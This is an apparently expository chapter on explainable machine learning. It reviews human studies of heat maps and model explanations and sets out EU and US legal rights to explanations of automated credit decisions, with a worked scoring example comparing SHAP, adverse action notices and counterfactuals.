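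In the first task, a network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. In the second, a network assigned leaves to one of two plant families that non-experts cannot tell apart by shape. In the third, a network often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table gives the percentage of predictions that participants got right, averaged over the three rounds. Guessing would get about half right. Occlusion covers parts of the image and records how the network's output changes. The control map marks parts of the image that tend to attract attention and does not depend on the network.

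| Shown during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Control map | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| Gradient × input | 65.7 | 79.6 | 56.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1 | 83.4 | 58.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Occlusion | 74.9 | 82.6 | 55.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

Explanations clearly helped in the first task, where Grad-CAM raised accuracy by 21 points. SmoothGrad was the only method with a significant benefit in both of the first two tasks. No method helped with the foxes, where Grad-CAM, the best method for the huskies, had the lowest score.

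Colin and colleagues suggest that heat maps show which part of an image a network uses, but not which features of that part matter. A map that highlights snow is enough for people to work out the network's rule, but one that highlights a fox's ears is not, because both fox species have ears and the map doesn't show whether their size, shape or colour matters. Consistent with this explanation, maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. But the comparison covers only three tasks, so something else about the fox images could have produced the same pattern.

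### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

A person who can predict a model's output may still be unable to tell when that output is wrong. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested this second ability in 19 studies with 50 people each. Participants saw a photograph and four heat maps or other explanations, one for each of four possible classes, and had to choose the correct class. The experimenters hid the class names so that participants could not rely on what they already knew about the classes. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

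With Grad-CAM maps for photographs of birds, participants chose the correct class 71.2% of the time when the model was right but only 26.4% when it was wrong. To choose correctly when the model was wrong, participants had to choose a different class from the model's. A faithful map would be expected to reflect the model's stronger evidence for the wrong class, so the low figure can be consistent with a faithful explanation. When asked instead which class the model had predicted, participants answered correctly for 53.6% of the model's errors. The maps therefore gave them some information about what the model would predict, but almost none about whether the prediction was right.

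In another task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM, they accepted 72.4% of the correct bird predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones, so they could barely tell the two apart. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations make people trust even incorrect predictions. But nobody judged the same predictions without an explanation, so we can't tell whether the explanations caused the trust. People may accept most of what a computer tells them anyway.

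Two of the methods in these studies explain a prediction by matching parts of the image to stored examples. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid the strength of each match and grouped the examples by class, which is not how such models make predictions. These methods' low scores may therefore partly reflect how the experimenters presented the explanations. This objection doesn't apply to the heat maps.

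### The accuracy of a person and a model together

Many studies find that people make better decisions when a model explains its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in these studies the model alone was more accurate than people were, with or without its help. In one study on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the model's help, while the model alone was right 87.0% of the time.

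In such cases an explanation can raise accuracy just by making people more obedient. Suppose there are two possible answers and the model is right with probability $p$. People accept a share $g_R$ of its right recommendations and a share $g_W$ of its wrong ones. Their accuracy is

$$p\,g_R + (1 - p)(1 - g_W)$$

If an explanation raises the shares of correct and incorrect model answers that people accept by $\delta$ each, their accuracy rises by $(2p - 1)\,\delta$, where $p$ is the model's accuracy. For a model that is right 87% of the time, a 10-point increase in acceptance adds 7.4 points to people's accuracy, even though they are no better at spotting the model's mistakes.

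Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good, so that each could correct the other. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance test. The model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions. Each condition had about 100 people. One group worked without help, and another saw the model's recommendation and confidence. Further groups also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words or phrases for reviews and a short written argument for logic questions.

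Showing people explanations along with the model's confidence did not make them significantly more accurate than showing the confidence alone. On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own, 89% when they saw the model's confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words supporting the predicted answer. In all three tasks, people working with the model did better than either did alone.

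The overall averages combine two opposite effects. Explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the model was right, but less accurate on beer reviews and logic questions when it was wrong. On book reviews, accuracy rose by about 5% even when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the model's mistakes on these reviews were obvious to people, who may have learned from them to trust the model less. Participants found out after every answer whether they had been right, which made such learning much easier than it would be in most real work.

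The researchers also tried to reduce over-reliance with "adaptive" explanations, which added the case for the second most likely answer when the model's confidence was low. People then agreed less often with the uncertain recommendations, as intended, but their final accuracy did not significantly improve.

Explanations written by one of the researchers were not significantly better than LIME's on the review tasks, so poor wording or odd choices by LIME were probably not the main problem. The recommendations came from RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people would work with a current system that can answer questions about its advice.

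### Fraud analysts at work

Most participants in the studies so far were paid volunteers on unfamiliar tasks. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, studied three professional fraud analysts who reviewed real online purchases with the help of a model already in use. The analysts worked first with the transaction data alone, then with the model's risk score added, and finally with an explanation as well. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees.

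The analysts were most accurate, and slowest, with the data alone. Adding the model's score made them faster but much less accurate. Adding explanations to the score recovered part of the lost accuracy, but the analysts still made more mistakes than they did without the model.

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the study with the same analysts and new transactions, under conditions closer to their normal work. The first study used a sample in which half the transactions were fraudulent, while the new one kept the actual rate of 15%. The analysts could now pass a doubtful case to a senior colleague, as they do at work. Each condition had 500 transactions, up from 200 or 300. In some conditions, the analysts saw random or irrelevant explanations, to test whether any benefit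 came from the explanations' content.

The researchers also replaced accuracy with a measure of lost money, which they call percent dollar regret:

$$\mathrm{PDR} = \frac{(\beta + \delta\lambda)\,V_{\text{blocked}} + \alpha\,V_{\text{missed}}}{(1 + \lambda)\,V_{\text{legitimate}}}$$

Here $V_{\text{blocked}}$ is the total value of legitimate purchases that the analysts blocked, $V_{\text{missed}}$ is the value of fraudulent purchases they let through, and $V_{\text{legitimate}}$ is the value of all legitimate purchases. The chance of losing a sale after blocking it is $\beta$, and the chance of losing the customer's future business is $\delta$. That future business is worth $\lambda$ times the purchase, and the cost of a missed fraud relative to its value is $\alpha$.

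For example, suppose $\alpha = 1.5$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0$, and legitimate purchases total $10,000. Two analysts who each make one mistake have the same accuracy, but one who lets through a $1,000 fraud has a regret of 15%, while one who blocks a legitimate $20 purchase has a regret of 0.1%.

With these changes, Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that any of the three methods improved the analysts' decisions beyond what the data and score already provided. Because they changed several things at once, it is unclear which change removed the earlier benefit. Both studies also used the same three analysts, and others might use explanations better or worse. Still, the difference in results is a good reason not to rely on a benefit measured under simplified conditions, even with expert participants.

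Amarasinghe and colleagues also criticise a well-known study in which five anaesthetists used a model with SHAP explanations to predict dangerously low blood oxygen during surgery. The doctors did better with this help than without it, but they never saw the model's prediction without an explanation, so the improvement could have come entirely from the prediction.

### Whether automatic scores predict the benefit

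Researchers would need evidence that better scores on deletion or similar tests mean more useful explanations before they could skip most experiments with people. Colin and colleagues compared each method's deletion score with how much it helped participants and found a weak, possibly negative relation. Some of the least useful methods in the husky and leaf tasks had some of the best deletion scores.

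This result is enough to reject using a good deletion score as evidence that an explanation will help someone. It does not show that faithfulness is useless to people, because deletion is a flawed measure of faithfulness and seems to favour scattered maps, which are hard to read. Six methods on three tasks also give few points for estimating a correlation.

HIVE tested people on several models, including BagNet, which makes a heat map for each class, adds up the values in each map and predicts the class with the highest total. The maps are therefore completely faithful to the last step of its decision. Yet participants struggled to tell which of four bird classes BagNet had predicted, because they could not add up the colours by eye. They were right only 50.4% of the time when BagNet's prediction was correct and 30.0% when it was wrong, compared with 25% for guessing.

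Kim and colleagues also checked three scores of how well a Grad-CAM map covers the object in the picture. The scores had almost no correlation with participants' confidence in the prediction and no clear relation to their choices among the four classes. These scores measure agreement with a human-drawn outline, so they test plausibility more than faithfulness.

People's opinions of explanations are not a reliable substitute either. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. On text, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, so the data don't rule out a modest benefit. In HIVE, participants said they would give up explanations only for a model that was 6.2 to 10.9 points more accurate, depending on how much was at stake, even though the explanations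 had barely helped them recognise errors.

Simplified tasks can mislead in the same way. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which success at forward simulation (guessing the model's output) did not predict whether the explanations helped people with a real decision. This is plausible, because fraud analysts see the model's score on their screen and never have to guess it.

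### Agreement with legal experts

Some researchers test whether an explanation matches the reasons an expert would give. This criterion is a form of plausibility and is separate from whether the explanation helps people. Several studies apply it to classifiers that predict from the facts of a case whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. In *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction*, Staliunaite, Valvoda and Satoh (2024) compared attribution scores with the reasons in the court's own rulings and found almost no agreement, with correlations between 0.003 and 0.094 in absolute value.

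In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) asked a lawyer to judge explanations directly. They trained a classifier on 3,146 cases, half of which involved a violation, and used two methods to extract the passages behind its predictions. MaRC searches for a short selection of words that preserves the prediction when kept and destroys it when removed. ISR tries several attribution methods on each case and keeps the passages whose removal changes the output most.

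One legal expert chose passages from the facts of ten cases, all involving the right to a fair trial or to private and family life. A second expert then saw only the passages chosen by the first expert, MaRC or ISR, and judged whether they supported a finding of violation and whether they were sufficient for it. The table gives the results with the automatic scores, which the researchers calculated on a larger set of cases. Higher is better for both faithfulness scores. The classifier's F1 score, a measure of classification performance, was 0.77 on the full text.

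| Method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | F1 from the passages alone | Cases failing both of the expert's criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | Not judged |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 7 of 10 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 9 of 10 |

The faithfulness scores only partly support the researchers' description of them as strong. ISR's sufficiency is barely above that of random passages. Its comprehensiveness score is better because it selects passages by the effect of removing them, which is what that score measures. MaRC similarly optimises for both scores, but its passages did not fully preserve the classifier's predictions, since the F1 score fell from 0.77 to 0.58.

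The expert complained mainly that the passages made no sense. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based" or parts of dates and paragraph numbers, and some stopped just before an essential word. The first expert had chosen whole paragraphs or long, unbroken parts of them. With one expert judging ten cases, the difference between seven and nine failures means little, but the fragments are so short that the overall verdict is hard to dismiss.

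Namazov and colleagues also tested whether language models could replace the second expert. Agreement reached at best a Cohen's kappa of 0.40 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.71), where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With agreement this low and uncertain, the study gives no good reason to trust such a replacement.

### A fault in the model or in the explanation

An expert may reject a faithful explanation because the classifier itself is flawed. For example, trials that take too long can violate the right to a fair hearing, so a classifier might learn that cases with many dates tend to end in a violation. A faithful explanation of that classifier would consist largely of dates, which a lawyer would rightly reject as legal reasoning. Replacing the dates with sensible legal passages would hide the classifier's flaw. The classifier was also at fault when LIME highlighted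 the snow behind a husky.

The training labels can also be the cause. Namazov and colleagues found that 3,549 training cases in an earlier collection of these cases were labelled as having no violation, but the court had reached that conclusion in only 652 of them. Most of the others were inadmissible, so the court never decided whether there had been a violation. A classifier trained on such labels could learn to recognise inadmissible cases, and an accurate explanation of its predictions would then have little to do with violations.

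The explanation method is at fault if the classifier does not depend on the passages the method highlights. An experimenter can check this by changing the highlighted dates and running the classifier again. MaRC's high comprehensiveness score is indirect evidence that the classifier depends on the passages MaRC highlights, because removing them reduced the classifier's confidence much more than removing random ones. But the methods removed different amounts of text, and the gaps left in the text may have affected the classifier for other reasons. When the researchers removed equal amounts and retrained the classifier, neither MaRC nor ISR was the best method.

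## What the law requires of an explanation

A refused applicant may have a legal right to an explanation, whether or not the explanation helps her in the way the experiments above measured. In the European Union, this right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, and from the AI Act of 2024. In the United States, it comes from two federal statutes of the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA).

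| Duty | Who owes it | To whom | About what | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation that controls the data | The person concerned | The logic of a fully automated decision | On request, normally within a month |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The provider of a high-risk system | The organisation using it | How to interpret and use the output | With the system |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using the system | The person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | On request |
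| ECOA and Regulation B | The lender | The applicant | The principal reasons for a refusal | Within 30 days of a complete application, or later on request |
| FCRA | A lender that used a credit score | The applicant | The score and the key factors that lowered it | With the notice of refusal |

### Fully automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person have a human intervene, express their view and contest the decision.

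Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision, and about its significance and likely consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to provide the same information without being asked, around the time they obtain someone's data, which is usually before they have made any decision.

Credit scoring exposed a gap in these rules. The agency that calculates a score could say that the lender makes the decision, while the lender may not know how the agency calculated the score. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, in which case the agency must provide the explanation.

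### The dispute over a right to explanation

For years, lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR entitles anyone to an explanation of an individual decision. The regulation mentions "an explanation of the decision reached" only in recital 71. Recitals are part of the preamble and create no rights by themselves, and the list of safeguards in Article 22 does not include explanation.

Goodman and Flaxman popularised the phrase "right to explanation" in 2016. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in 2017 that no such right existed. They pointed out that the legislators had considered a binding right but left it in a non-binding recital of the GDPR. They also argued that Article 15 could cover only how a system works in general, because it uses the same words as Articles 13 and 14, which apply before there is a decision to explain. Selbst and Powles answered in the same year that information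 is meaningful only if the person can use it, for example to contest a decision, and that a general description of the system may not be enough for that.

Wachter and colleagues made a good argument from the text, but they gave little weight to the purpose of the information. The Court of Justice relied mainly on that purpose when it decided the question in 2025.

### The refusal of a €10 phone contract

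The case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The country's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling CK any more than it already had, and lost in 2019.

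Dun & Bradstreet had told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the court in Vienna that later heard the case, this information indicated that she was a very good credit risk, but the actual profiling had classed her as unable to afford €10 a month. If so, the explanation she received did not apply to the result that was used.

The city authorities nevertheless declined to enforce the 2019 judgment, because they thought the company had said enough. CK challenged the refusal, and the Vienna court asked an expert what the company still owed her. The expert listed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK on each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months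 before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

### What the Court of Justice decided

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025), the Court of Justice recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of the result it produced for the person. The court reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision, or give their view of it, unless they understand the reasons for it.

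The organisation must therefore explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal requirement. If the Vienna court confirms that the real profiling differed from the "equal weighting" account, Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it reached its result.

The explanation must also be concise and intelligible. The court held that a complex mathematical formula does not meet this standard, and neither does a detailed description of every step. The ruling does not forbid a company from disclosing its formula, but sending CK the formula alone would not fulfil the duty. A company also cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse.

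For profiling like CK's, the court suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Such a counterfactual explanation might say that she would have passed with two more years at the same address. The suggestion covers only this kind of profiling and leaves the assessment to the Vienna court. It is unclear whether a counterfactual would be enough without a description of the procedure, because the court's main ruling requires an explanation of procedure and principles and does not mention changed data.

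In the English text of the judgment, the person must be able to understand which of her data the system used. The Court of Justice's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The press release is not binding, but its wording fits the ruling better, because a list of data alone would not explain a procedure.

### Trade secrets and checking the explanation

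Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that considers the information protected must hand it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the applicant may see. The same applies if the information contains other people's personal data.

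This arrangement partly answers the Vienna court's worry that companies could give false explanations with impunity. An authority or court that receives the protected material can compare the company's explanation with the calculation, which a refused applicant usually cannot do. The judges confirmed CK's right to check that the personal data about her are correct, but they did not say that she must receive everything she would need to check the explanation herself, such as the expert's list of other people's scores.

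In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR so that a lender could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The change would affect when organisations may automate decisions more than what they must explain afterwards. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the proposed GDPR amendments were still under negotiation as of August 2026.

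### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or has it developed, from the deployer, who uses it. Under Article 13, the provider of a high-risk system must make it transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that describe, where applicable, what the system can do to help explain its output. Article 13 gives no rights to people affected by a decision.

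Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person a right to an explanation from the deployer of an AI system. It covers decisions that rely on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, which includes systems for credit scoring and hiring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision, so that she can exercise her rights.

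According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, the Article 86 right to an explanation does not cover safety components of critical infrastructure, such as the water and gas supply, but it does apply even when a human takes part in the decision. If a bank officer refuses a loan after considering a model's score along with other evidence, the refusal may fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR but still fall under Article 86.

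Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so the guide overstates the overlap when it calls the two rights cumulative. The Court of Justice has since found a right to explanation in the GDPR, so Article 86 will probably matter most for decisions that people make with a system's help.

### Whether Article 86 already applies

The EU amended the AI Act's timetable shortly before most of the Act was due to start applying, through the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its preamble cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

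The Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which cover the classification of high-risk systems, the requirements for them and the obligations of providers and deployers. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for systems in products that other EU safety laws cover. Article 13 is in Section 2, so providers of credit-scoring systems do not have to supply the instructions it requires until December 2027.

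Going by the text, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The amended *Article 113* makes that the general start date, and its listed exceptions do not include Chapter IX, which contains Article 86. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing for companies, likewise gives 2 August as the start date for every remaining provision that the Omnibus did not postpone.

It is unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 yet. It covers "high-risk" systems, but Article 6, which classifies the systems listed in Annex III as high-risk, is in Section 1, which has been postponed. A lender could therefore argue that no credit-scoring system is legally high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that legislators named three sections to postpone and could have included Article 86. The applicant's reading fits the list of dates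 better. But Article 6 also exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, and until it applies there is no settled way to tell which systems are exempt.

Even if she is correct, she may find the right hard to use before then. The deployer's duty to tell people that it is using a high-risk system on them is in the postponed Section 3, so she may not know there is anything to ask about. The deployer cannot yet demand the provider's instructions under Article 13. The Act as adopted in 2024 also exempted operators of high-risk systems already on the market before 2 August 2026, unless their design later changed significantly, so lenders with older systems may have a further defence.

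### The principal reasons for a refusal in the United States

ECOA forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex and age. In 1976 Congress also required them to give reasons when they refuse credit. A Senate committee expected that lenders who had to explain their decisions would discriminate less, and that refused applicants would learn where their credit was deficient.

Regulation B, which implements the Act, gives a lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses, it must send an adverse action notice that either states the specific principal reasons or tells the applicant that she can request them. These rules apply whether a person or a model made the decision. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, explains that a lender's reasons are not specific enough if it merely cites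 its internal standards or says that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, publishes an official commentary on it. *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors that the lender "actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out any principal reason. This rule puts faithfulness ahead of plausibility. If the age of the applicant's car lowered her score, the lender must say so in the notice, even if she cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

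The lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence." An applicant can guess that the period was too short, but "number of credit accounts" could mean too many or too few. The commentary does not require a specific number of reasons, but says that more than four are unlikely to help.

The reasons must also come from the stage at which the application failed. If an applicant passes the scoring model and an officer then refuses her, the reasons must relate to the officer's review. If a lender automatically refuses anyone who has declared bankruptcy, the notice must name the bankruptcy.

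### Choosing which reasons to state

When a refusal is based on a scoring system, the commentary accepts several ways of choosing the principal reasons. One is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed. Another is to make the same comparison with the average for all applicants. The commentary also accepts any other method that gives substantially similar results to either of these.

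These two methods can give different answers. Suppose a lender adds up points for three factors and requires a total of 65, and an applicant gets 45.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 25 | 40 |
| Repayment history | 15 | 30 | 32 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 12 | 13 |
| Total | 45 | 67 | 85 |

She falls furthest short on repayment history (by 15 points) when compared with applicants who just passed, but on income (by 20 points) when compared with all applicants. If the lender gives two reasons, the choice of comparison matters little because both methods select income and repayment history. With dozens of factors, the two methods could produce lists of four reasons that differ in content as well as order, and the commentary would allow either list.

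### The key factors behind a credit score

The FCRA concerns the files and scores that lenders obtain from outside. It requires lenders to tell people when such information counted against them, so that they can check their files and dispute errors. A lender that used a credit score in refusing an applicant must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or up to five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries about the applicant's credit.

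Key factors explain the credit score, while ECOA's principal reasons explain the lender's decision. Suppose a lender refuses a loan because the applicant's income is too low for the repayments. Her credit score may not include income, and its key factors might be high card balances and several recent inquiries. If the notice gave only these, she might pay off her cards and apply again with the same income. The CFPB commentary therefore states that disclosing the key factors does not satisfy ECOA. The notice also can't just say that the lender consulted a credit report, but must name what in the report led to the refusal, such as late payments.

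### Withdrawn guidance and new rules

Two CFPB circulars applied these duties to complex models. Circular 2022-03, which the CFPB (2022) announced in a press release, stated that lenders must give specific reasons even when they rely on complex algorithms. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022) explained that a lender may violate the Act by using a model so complex that the lender cannot say why an applicant was refused. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024) stated that a lender may not simply tick reasons on the checklist in the regulation's sample forms if they do not accurately and specifically describe its actual reasons.

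The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it said it would issue guidance only where necessary and where doing so reduced the burden of compliance. It also said it was cutting back enforcement and that nobody had a strong claim to rely on non-binding documents. It described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final", but Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed both circulars as withdrawn on 2 April 2026.

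The withdrawal did not change the statute, Regulation B or the official commentary. The commentary requires a lender to disclose its actual reasons and makes no exception for complex models. A lender that cannot say why its model refused an applicant is therefore in much the same legal position as before. The lender is less likely to face action from the CFPB, which said it would not prioritise enforcing the withdrawn guidance, but other regulators share responsibility for many lenders, and refused applicants can sue under ECOA.

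A CFPB rule that changed Regulation B more directly took effect on 21 July 2026, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). None of the changes summarised in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* concerns adverse action notices. But the rule removes the "effects test" and states that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability, or liability for a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. Applicants could previously use the reasons in their notices as evidence of such a practice. Under the amended regulation, those reasons are useful mainly as evidence of deliberate discrimination.

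A second rule, dated 1 May 2026, removed "denial-reason data" from the information that lenders must collect and report to the CFPB on small-business loans. It does not affect the reasons that lenders must give applicants.

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, covering important decisions in areas such as employment, housing and health care as well as lending. As enacted, it required a deployer whose high-risk system contributed to an adverse decision to disclose the principal reasons for the decision, how and to what degree the system contributed, and the types and sources of the data. The person affected could also correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. In 2025 the legislature postponed the start date from February 2026 to 30 June 2026, which left another session to revise the law, so the 2024 text may not reflect Colorado companies' current obligations.

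## Where technical and legal explanations diverge

Suppose a lender scores applicants on yearly income, debt and length of credit history, which it measures by the age of their oldest open account. Its model adds one point for every €1,000 of income, subtracts two for every €1,000 of debt and adds two for every year of history. The lender refuses anyone who scores below 30. One applicant earns €34,000 and has a recorded debt of €9,000 and two years of history, so she scores $34 - 18 + 4 = 20$. A loan officer could overrule the model but confirms the refusal without looking further, and we can assume that the law treats the decision as fully automated.

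The lender's record is out of date. She has already repaid €5,000 of the debt, and with the correct figure she would score exactly 30 and get the loan.

### Four explanations of one refusal

If US and EU law both applied to her, she could receive any of these explanations, and all of them would be accurate about the model:

| Output | What she reads |
|---|---|
| SHAP list | Credit history −16, income −8, debt −2 |
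| Adverse action notice | "Length of credit history; income" |
| Counterfactual explanation | "With an income of €44,000, you would have received the loan." |
| Account meant to satisfy C-203/22 | "Our system adds points for income and credit history and subtracts points for debt. We used an income of €34,000, a debt of €9,000 and a credit history of two years. You scored 20 and needed 30. With €5,000 less debt, you would have passed." |

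The last row is only a plausible draft, because the Court of Justice did not prescribe a form of words.

The SHAP list depends on a reference group that it does not name. Because this model only adds up points, SHAP (in the version that fills in features independently) gives each feature the difference between her points and the group's average:

| | Income | Debt | Credit history |
|---|---|---|---|
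| Her points | 34 | −18 | 4 |
| Average of all applicants | 42 | −16 | 20 |
| Average of those who just passed | 35 | −8 | 4 |
| SHAP, compared with all applicants | −8 | −2 | −16 |
| SHAP, compared with those who just passed | −1 | −10 | 0 |

Credit history is the main factor in one comparison and contributes nothing in the other. For a model like this, the SHAP scores equal the shortfalls that lenders should look for under the US commentary when they choose principal reasons. The lender can therefore comply with the commentary's method by printing the top two entries from the first comparison as the notice.

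The pass mark of 30 appears only in the last explanation. The counterfactual shows how far she fell short, but only in terms of income. It is unclear whether C-203/22 requires a lender to disclose its pass mark, and a lender might claim the number is a trade secret.

None of the four texts mentions the officer, although the officer's role affects her rights. A lender wanting to avoid the GDPR's duty to explain automated decisions could overstate that role, but Article 86 of the AI Act might still apply.

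The most serious omission is the wrong debt figure, which cost her the loan. The SHAP list ranks debt as the least important factor, the notice leaves it out, and the counterfactual concerns income, so all three lead her away from the error. The account in the last row lists the data used, so she can see the mistake and ask the lender to correct it.

### Where the law asks for less than full faithfulness

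The notice omits the applicant's debt, although lower debt alone would have reversed the decision. A researcher who required an explanation to include every influential feature would reject the notice. US law accepts it because the lender may choose its reasons by comparing her with all applicants. The notice also need not tell her whether her history was too long or too short. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that neither of the commentary's two methods measures how far the applicant was from the decision boundary, the line between acceptance and refusal.

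EU law also accepts a partial account. The Court of Justice did not ask for a description of every step, and Article 86 requires an explanation of the "main elements" of a decision. A more faithful explanation is therefore not necessarily closer to compliance, because it may add detail the law does not require or still omit something the law does require.

Different laws also require different kinds of explanation. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, compared company law, data protection, product safety and product liability. A company director who relies on a model may need an explanation to check that its recommendation is plausible, while a refused applicant needs one to question the decision. An investigation of a product's safety may require an explanation of the whole model. Fresz and colleagues conclude that current methods do not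 fully meet the requirements of any of these fields, especially because the methods cannot guarantee a correct explanation or indicate how likely one is to be right.

### Reasons, causes and justification

The explanations in the example attribute the refusal to the model's features. But the refusal was also caused by something outside the model, the lender's failure to update a record. No attribution method could discover this from the model and the figure of €9,000. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) gives a medical example of the same limit. If smoking caused a patient's disease but the data contain only age, blood pressure and similar features, an explanation cannot name smoking and might name age instead.

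Whether the lender's rule is justified is a separate question. Someone who moved to the country two years ago may have repaid every debt for twenty years elsewhere, yet this lender would give her only four points for credit history. She would learn from a perfectly faithful explanation that the rule exists, but to argue against it, she would need to know whether short histories predict missed payments and whether the rule unfairly disadvantages some groups.

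The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, whom Bordt and colleagues quote, argues that data protection law requires organisations to justify automated decisions, not to explain their heuristics. On that view, even the fullest account in the example is incomplete. It describes the procedure, so the person affected can see what to challenge, but it gives no reason to think the procedure is a good one.

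### The case for counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that organisations explain decisions by describing a change that would have led to a different result. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and learn what to change to get a better result. In their example, a lender refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and tells him he would have received it if his income had been £45,000.

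A counterfactual explanation gives the original values of some variables and alternative values that would have changed the model's score if everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, the alternative values are as close as possible to the original ones.

A counterfactual explanation relates the decision to facts about the person, so nobody has to explain the internal state of a model that may contain millions of variables. The organisation can also keep most of the model secret. Wachter and colleagues wanted people to receive counterfactuals for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, including partly automated ones. They saw counterfactuals as a compromise that organisations and the people affected could both accept.

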